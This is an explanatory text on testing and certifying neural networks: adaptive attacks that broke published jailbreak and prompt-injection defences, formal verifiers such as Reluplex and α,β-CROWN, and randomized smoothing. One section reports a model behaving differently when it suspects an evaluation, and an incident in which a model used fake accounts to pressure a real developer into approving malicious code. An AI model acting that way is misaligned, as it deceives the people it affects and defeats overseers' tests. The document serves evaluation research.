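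In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Three defences that had let through only 1% or 2% of a standard set of prompt injections let through at least 95% of the new attacks. One of the more resistant defences, a program that screens inputs, let through 71%.

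The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search programs with small budgets. A fixed list shows whether a defence stops old attacks, and designers may have used similar examples to build the defence. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In a selected group of scenarios, the participants together found a successful attack every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. Because this compares many people with one program, it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program. The success rates for different defences come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list is poor evidence of robustness.

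### Systems that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is reasonable for a sign classifier, which responds only to the picture. But a language model can notice clues that it is in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for consistent behaviour whether or not the model believes it is in a test.

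The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being tested or acted on that belief. A comparable figure for ordinary use would make it more informative. If the model considered the possibility just as often during real work, doing so would not show that it could tell tests from ordinary use.

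Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to look for effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour. As cheema reports, 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

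The effect on a certificate could be large. Suppose a system always behaves well when it suspects that it is being tested, which happens in 96% of trials but rarely in ordinary use. Of 2,995 trials without a failure, only about 120 would then provide evidence about ordinary use. Those would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2.5 in 100, instead of below 1 in 1,000.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real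 people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

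### What a failed attack entitles a certifier to say

An attack test can still support a useful claim if the certifier documents the search. The record should name the version of the system, the changes the attackers could make and what they knew about the defence. It should also list their methods, their computing time or hours of work, and all their results. If the attackers found nothing, the certifier can say that this effort produced no counterexample against this version within these limits. Another attacker with the same methods and no more resources would then probably fail too.

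The certifier can't say that no counterexample exists. The record also doesn't give the probability that one exists, because the attackers didn't draw their attempts at random from all possible attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the search would probably have found any weakness that existed. Athalye and colleagues list several ways to check this. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed, and raising the limit should raise the success rate. A search with many steps should do better than a single-step search, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do better than one without it. Random trials shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

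The defence that coarsened pixel values failed one of these checks in its designers' own results. Its accuracy was 80% against an attacker with full knowledge, but 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. A certifier who compared the two figures could have seen that the full-knowledge attack, which should have been the stronger one, wasn't working properly.

A fixed budget prevents a developer from choosing a conveniently weak attack. AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, with 100 rounds for each gradient search and 5,000 queries for the random one. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence. They warn that the number of rounds is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because ordinary PGD stops improving after a few.

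Researchers disagree about whether the effort needed for a successful attack is a measure of robustness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a network is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, counts added effort as progress. The institute's testers needed minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, although they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Extra hours may discourage a casual attacker, but they matter little to a determined one, especially if the first person to succeed can share the method. A certifier can report the time taken as a measure of the effort an attack requires, provided they also state that the attack succeeded.

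Independent attackers are useful because designers can misjudge their own defences. The designers of the random resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the full range of random changes, and it reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

The attack should also be adaptive, meaning the attackers design it after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defence in response, the attackers have to start again with the new version.

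Training on adversarial examples has held up well under deliberate attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the best-known version. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered that version's accuracy by only three points. The most robust networks in Croce and Hein's comparison all used variations of adversarial training.

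## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

A failed attack does not rule out a counterexample. A formal verifier can determine whether one exists because it analyzes all the permitted inputs together instead of trying them one at a time. To do this, it represents the network as a set of equations and inequalities.

### From a network to a set of constraints

Most of the calculation in a neural network consists of weighted sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then outputs the sum *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written as max(0, *z*).

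A very small network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the specification requires *y* to stay above 0 when each input moves by up to *ε* from 0.5. The permitted inputs form a square centred on (0.5, 0.5). Only one of the two differences can be positive, so *y* is 1 minus the gap between *x*₁ and *x*₂. That gap is at most 2*ε*, so the requirement holds whenever *ε* is below 0.5. Because the right answer is known, the network is useful for comparing methods.

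A verifier looks for an input that breaks the specification. With *ε* = 0.3, it looks for numbers that meet all of these constraints:

- 0.2 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 0.8 and 0.2 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 0.8
- *z*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁
- *h*₁ = max(0, *z*₁) and *h*₂ = max(0, *z*₂)
- *y* = 1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂
- *y* ≤ 0

The last line describes the failure. If these constraints have no solution, the specification holds for the whole square.

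According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), a network without its activation functions, here the ReLUs, is a list of linear constraints, which standard algorithms handle easily. Each ReLU is either active, with *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*, or inactive, with *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0. Two ReLUs allow four combinations, and 300 allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination.

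### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A certifier can use an incomplete verifier but can't rely on a "proof" from an unsound one.

A tool can declare a property proved while providing only the kind of evidence a test does. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 edition of the verification competition VNN-COMP, samples a network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and declares a property proved if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. Ladner and colleagues report that SobolBox answered all 60 problems in one set correctly, but the organisers penalised two of its answers in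 another set of 21.

### Bounding the output

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each later value. For the small network with *ε* = 0.2, the steps are:

1. Both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both differences, *z*₁ and *z*₂, lie between −0.4 and 0.4.
3. Both ReLU outputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂, lie between 0 and 0.4.
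4. The output *y* is therefore at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2.

This proves the requirement for every point in the square using a few additions and subtractions. The true minimum is 0.6, so the bound is correct but loose.

With *ε* = 0.3, both differences lie between −0.6 and 0.6, and the same steps give *y* ≥ 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. This result is inconclusive because the method can't rule out that *y* falls to −0.2, but doesn't show that it can. Because the interval method computes each value's range separately, it allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to reach 0.6 together, although that would require *x*₁ to be both above and below *x*₂.

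Linear bound propagation keeps more of it. For a ReLU whose input lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the output never rises above the straight line from (*l*, 0) to (*u*, *u*):

*h* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

With *l* = −0.6 and *u* = 0.6, this gives *h*₁ ≤ 0.5*z*₁ + 0.3 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.5*z*₂ + 0.3. Since *z*₂ = −*z*₁, adding the bounds cancels the *z* terms and gives *h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ 0.6. The output is therefore at least 0.4, which proves the requirement. This bound equals the true minimum because the network is so symmetrical. In a larger network, linear bounds usually lose some accuracy at each layer.

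The verifier can also choose among lines below a ReLU, since *h* ≥ *sz* holds for any slope *s* from 0 to 1. With slope 1 for *h*₁ and 0 for *h*₂, the upper bound on *y* is 1.6, but with equal slopes it is exactly 1. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool in the competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, which the "α" in its name refers to. It runs these calculations on graphics processors, so it can bound many regions at once.

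### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each one separately. For *ε* = 0.3, the natural split is into *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ and *x*₁ ≤ *x*₂. In the first part, *z*₂ can't be positive, so *h*₂ = 0. Since *h*₁ is at most 0.6, even simple intervals show that *y* is at least 0.4. The second part gives the same bound with *h*₁ and *h*₂ exchanged. The two parts cover the whole square, so the two bounds together prove the requirement.

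This method is called branch-and-bound. In general, the verifier repeats four steps:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the current region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, mark the region as proved.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. If there is still no answer, split the region and return to step 1 for each part.

The verifier can split on a ReLU, as above, or on the range of an input. Cutting the range of *x*₁ at 0.5 also works for the small network, since intervals then give *y* ≥ 0.1 in both halves. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. For a road-sign picture made up of 2,700 numbers, halving every range once would create 2 to the power of 2,700 regions. PyRAT, a tool developed at the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

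Branch-and-bound is sound if its bounds are sound and the parts cover the whole region. Splitting on ReLUs can also make it complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and a linear solver can solve them exactly. But the number of parts can double with each split, so a complete verifier is guaranteed to return an answer only if it has no time limit, and one that stops after two minutes may not return one.

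### Exact solving

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. It adds a variable *a* to each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant *M*:

*h* ≥ 0,  *h* ≥ *z*,  *h* ≤ *Ma*,  *h* ≤ *z* + *M*(1 − *a*)

These inequalities force *h* = *z* when *a* = 1 and *h* = 0 when *a* = 0. The optimiser then finds the lowest possible *y*, which would be 0.4 for *ε* = 0.3.

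The constant *M* must be at least as large as the absolute value of any *z* that can occur. Suppose an engineer sets *M* = 0.4 for the small network with *ε* = 0.55. The inequalities would then exclude every input where *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ by more than 0.4. The optimiser would report a minimum of 0.6, which would appear to prove the requirement even though the requirement is false. Mixed-integer programming is sound and complete only if the constraints describe the network correctly.

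Reluplex is an exact method designed for ReLU networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Their method lets the two sides of a ReLU disagree for a while and repairs them as the search proceeds. On the small network with *ε* = 0.55, the search could go like this:

1. Start at the centre, where *y* = 1. A failure needs *y* ≤ 0, so raise *h*₁ to 1.
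2. Now *h*₁ = 1 but *z*₁ = 0, which breaks the ReLU rule. Repair it by raising *z*₁ to 1, with *x*₁ = 1.05 and *x*₂ = 0.05.
3. All the constraints now hold, with *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = 0. The point (1.05, 0.05) is a counterexample, because *y* has to be above 0.

With *ε* = 0.3, no such repair works. Neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ can exceed 0.6, so a failure requires both to be positive, and repairing one ReLU breaks the other. Reluplex then splits the problem, as branch-and-bound does, and finds a contradiction in each part. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after five repairs had failed to settle it. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this delay helps because the search can often ignore many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty.

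Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover its results.

### A failure that random tests often miss

With *ε* = 0.55, each input ranges from −0.05 to 1.05. At the corner (1.05, −0.05), the difference is 1.1 and *y* is −0.1, so this point is another counterexample.

The output is 0 or below in two small triangles at opposite corners of the square, where the inputs differ by at least 1. Each triangle has two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.005. The square has an area of 1.21, so failures fill about 0.8% of it. The probability that 100 uniformly random tests all miss them is (1 − 0.00826)¹⁰⁰, or about 44%. About 360 tests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

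A gradient search would do much better because it would move straight toward a corner from almost any starting point. A single counterexample from a search or a verifier doesn't show whether failures cover 0.8% of the square or 80%.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Result for *ε* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or gradient search | Gives no proofs | No | No failure found |
| Interval bounds | Yes | No | *y* ≥ −0.2, inconclusive |
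| Linear bounds | Yes | No | *y* ≥ 0.4, proved |
| Branch-and-bound on ReLUs | Yes | Yes, if a linear solver settles the final parts exactly | *y* ≥ 0.4, proved |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes, if *M* is large enough | Yes, if *M* is large enough | Minimum *y* = 0.4, proved |
| Reluplex | Yes | Yes | No solution with *y* ≤ 0, proved |

These entries assume exact arithmetic.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance study

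Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory limits of certified flight hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't show that a network behaves well between the tested points.

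Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks.

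| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
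| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
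| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. No search averaged a depth of more than about 70 nested splits, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

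Each proof covers only the situation in its specification. The third property, for example, concerns intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast, so its proof guarantees nothing about an intruder at 1,400 feet.

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away, and the specification was too strict to allow this. A specification can also be too lenient, and a proof that a network meets it would look just as convincing.

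Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check local robustness around five arbitrary points on one network. Larger perturbations took much longer to check. For one point, Reluplex proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice, but the proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. For another point, it proved robustness up to 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. Proving global robustness was feasible only on small networks, because it requires comparing two copies of the network over the whole input range, which doubles the number of ReLUs.

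General-purpose solvers at the time did poorly on eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Of four solvers for logical constraints, two solved two problems each and the others solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Progress since then has been fast. The 2026 competition included 186 problems from the same networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The first 45 problems in the results appear to test property 1 on each network, and PyRAT proved each of them in under three seconds. The competition's faster hardware explains part of the improvement over the 110 hours in 2017. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can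 run the leading tool on these networks from commercial software.

### Why no verifier is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

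Finding a violation belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. To show that it is among the hardest problems in NP, Katz and colleagues translated a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and calculates "not C" as 1 − C. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the three values in a clause, one ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

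clause value = 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

The value of a clause is 1 if at least one of its three values is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Additional ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

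Nobody has shown whether NP-complete problems can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier. Even networks built from 3-SAT problems can be manageable. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. A certifier therefore has to attempt a proof to find out whether one is feasible for a given network and specification.

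### What the 2026 competition shows

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track covered 467 networks and had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, which the participants chose by vote. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. α,β-CROWN also answered all 245 problems in a second track. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

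The overall figure hides large differences between the sets, as a selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows:

| Problem set | Parameters in the largest network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
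| Photographs, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, is a poor guide to how difficult a proof will be. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter network but failed on more than a third of those for vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the permitted input changes and on the operations in the network. Some of the 18 properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind large language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs.

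The traffic-sign networks from Postovan and Erașcu's study still have no proofs three years after the 2023 competition. They use a sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 as its input passes zero. If the input's range extends to both sides of zero, the output can be either value, no matter how narrow the range is. This makes useful bounds hard to obtain, but the 36 counterexamples show that most of the properties were false and so could not have been proved.

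The properties also covered much more than changes to pixels. For the component-life networks, Collins Aerospace asked whether the estimate stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, and whether it moves in the right direction as readings rise or fall. Other sets covered the stability of a flying robot's controller, limits on the flow of electricity in a power grid, and tiny movements of a camera. In the sentence set, a language model first turned each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that processed those numbers.

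The 94% isn't an estimate of how often a verifier will succeed on a new product, because the designers of several sets had removed problems that were too easy and participants had tuned their tools for the competition. For one new set, the organiser chose 60 problems of varying difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Easy problems can be solved with much simpler tools. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs a gradient search and then computes linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46% of the main track without a graphics processor.

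The evidence for the proofs is also weaker than the evidence for the counterexamples. The organisers ran each counterexample through the network, but they accepted a reported proof unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. The designers of the vision-transformer set had removed almost every picture with a known adversarial example, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. On that set, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. On other sets, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as wrong or unsupported.

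Problems with known answers are a better check on soundness. One set contained deliberately hidden counterexamples that a gradient search is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN answered 59 of the set's 60 problems correctly and received its only main-track penalty for the other. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set and 86 on the sentence problems. PyRAT and Vibecheck received none in the main track, although an AI coding agent wrote Vibecheck in two months. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would mean a certifier no longer had to trust the verifier itself.

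### The process in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes three main steps for using formal methods. The engineer first defines a mathematical model that captures all the system's possible behaviours, then states the requirement mathematically, and finally applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

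The standard covers several families of methods. Solvers include Reluplex and mixed-integer programming. Abstract interpretation replaces exact sets of values with simpler shapes that contain them, as interval bounds do. Reachability analysis and model checking examine which states a system can enter. ISO/IEC intends these methods for a system's whole life, from design and validation to deployment and monitoring. The standard describes them as a complement to statistical testing that can be hard to scale up.

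Before proving anything, the engineer has to define the domain using clearly stated attributes, such as pixel brightness or maximum sentence length. The standard then gives four kinds of criteria for judging robustness within that domain.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. An engineer can ask whether the variation stays below a given limit, or how large the stable region is. The small network is stable for any *ε* below 0.5. A stability criterion has to hold throughout the domain, so good results on a test set aren't enough. ISO/IEC recommends stability criteria for classification and other decisions, where the right answer should be the same across the region. Comparing two networks by their stability is fair only if they perform the same task and the engineer applies the same criterion to the same domain.

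**Sensitivity** is how much the output varies when the inputs change. The engineer works out this variation and which inputs cause it, then compares the result with what experts expect. In the small network with *ε* = 0.3, *y* ranges from 0.4 to 1, and moving one input changes *y* by no more than the input moved. Some variation is desirable, since a collision-avoidance system has to give different advice for different intruders.

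**Relevance** ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. The two inputs of the small network are equally important. For ACAS Xu, an engineer could check whether the distance to a nearby intruder affects the advice more than a small difference in speed does. A surprising ranking might reveal that a network relies on the wrong information, even if its answers are stable.

**Reachability** concerns whether an AI agent can enter a given set of states in its environment. Checking this requires a model of the environment as well as of the network. The ten ACAS Xu properties each concern a single piece of advice. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision depends on a sequence of decisions and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

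## Certificates that combine proof with random sampling

A certificate can rest partly on proof and partly on random samples. In the best-known method, randomized smoothing, a certifier tests a classifier on inputs with random noise added. A theorem then turns the result into a guarantee against every change up to a certain size that an attacker could make to the input. The guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

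### How randomized smoothing works

Smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, *f*, into a new one, *g*. To label a picture, *g* makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a picture as follows:

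1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label. Reusing the first 100 would favour a label that had merely been lucky.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on *p*ₐ, the probability that *f* gives this label to a noisy copy. The usual confidence level is 99.9%.
4. If the bound is 50% or less, stop without a certificate.
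5. Otherwise, put the bound in place of *p*ₐ in this formula:

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.64 for 95% and about 3.09 for 99.9%. The certificate is the claim that *g* gives the same label to every picture less than *R* from the original in straight-line distance.

The lower bound on *p*ₐ is a statistical estimate, since nobody can calculate the exact probability for a neural network, but the step from *p*ₐ to *R* is a theorem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains the idea behind the theorem: a small change to a picture can alter *f*'s answer arbitrarily, but it barely changes the cloud of points around the picture that *g* relies on.

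To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible *f*. Suppose an attacker changes the picture by *δ*, which moves the whole cloud by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that give the label to a share *p*ₐ of the original cloud, the worst one divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of the shifted cloud is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. With *p*ₐ at 94.8%, *σ* at 0.5 and a change of size 0.5, even the worst classifier gives the label to 73% of the noisy copies. The share falls to 50% when the change reaches 0.81, which is the certified radius. The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Unlike RoMA, it requires only the added noise, not the network's confidence values, to follow a bell curve. Cohen and colleagues also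 proved that no larger radius can be certified from *p*ₐ alone.

### A worked case

With *σ* = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the results are:

| Copies with the top label | Lower bound on *p*ₐ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 95,000 | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| 80,000 | 79.6% | 0.41 |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.12 |

The first row uses the zero-failure calculation for clean trials. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000. Unanimity is the best possible result, so a sample of this size cannot certify a radius above about 3.8*σ*, even for a classifier that gives every picture the same label. The limit is 3.2*σ* for 10,000 copies and about 4.35*σ* for a million, so extra samples raise it very little.

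More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the pictures harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports both effects on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. With the noise level *σ* at 0.5, a classifier labelled 74.4% of the pictures correctly and certified the correct label at a radius of at least 1.5 for 34.8%. It certified none at a radius of 2 because the limit was 1.6. With *σ* at 1.0, 24.0% of the pictures reached a radius of 2, but ordinary accuracy fell to 56.0%.

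The practical meaning of a radius depends on the size of the picture. Changing every color value in a 30-by-30-pixel road sign by 3 steps out of 255 gives a distance of 0.61, so the certificate for 95,000 matching copies covers all such changes. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 150,528 color values. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one of them by 255 steps or 100 of them by about 25 steps each, but can change all of them equally by only two-thirds of a step.

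### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy against all changes smaller than each radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Sun and colleagues (2025) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 60.6% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 48.0% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 33.6% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 17.0% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | – | 29% |

Much of the progress comes from removing the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures, to clean each noisy copy. Certified accuracy fell from 71.1% at the smallest radius tested to 13.1% at the largest. Cleaning also introduces errors, so in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on the cleaned pictures most likely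 to mislead it.

Their figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 photographs. Even if those are a fair sample, the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The column also combines two noise levels, because 10,000 copies with *σ* at 0.5 can't certify a radius of 2. A buyer would have to choose one level and accept its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues instead built a single system that chooses the noise level for each picture. It has to certify both the choice of noise and the label. The chances of error in these two steps add up, so each is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%. The researchers also wrote their theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

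Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying a standard set of 50,000 pictures takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Diffusion models can make it much slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) measured 52 minutes for a single picture with one earlier method. Their model, which combines cleaning and classification in one step, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 85 on average compared with a standard diffusion-based method, and had higher certified accuracy.

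### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier *g*, not the original network *f*, so it doesn't apply if a manufacturer installs *f* in the car to save time. Labelling a picture takes fewer noisy copies than certifying it. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per picture, but it declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied. The certificate guarantees that *g*'s true majority label stays the same, but not that a vote with few copies will produce an answer.

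Each certificate applies to one picture and one kind of distance. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 numbers by half the scale moves the picture a distance of about 8.7, far outside any radius in the table. A slight rotation can also exceed the radius.

The chance of error applies separately to each picture, so with 50,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, up to 50 could be wrong on average. A certifier who wants 99.9% confidence that all of them are correct can allow each an error chance of only 1 in 50 million. This stricter limit slightly reduces the largest possible radius with 100,000 copies, from 3.8*σ* to about 3.6*σ*.

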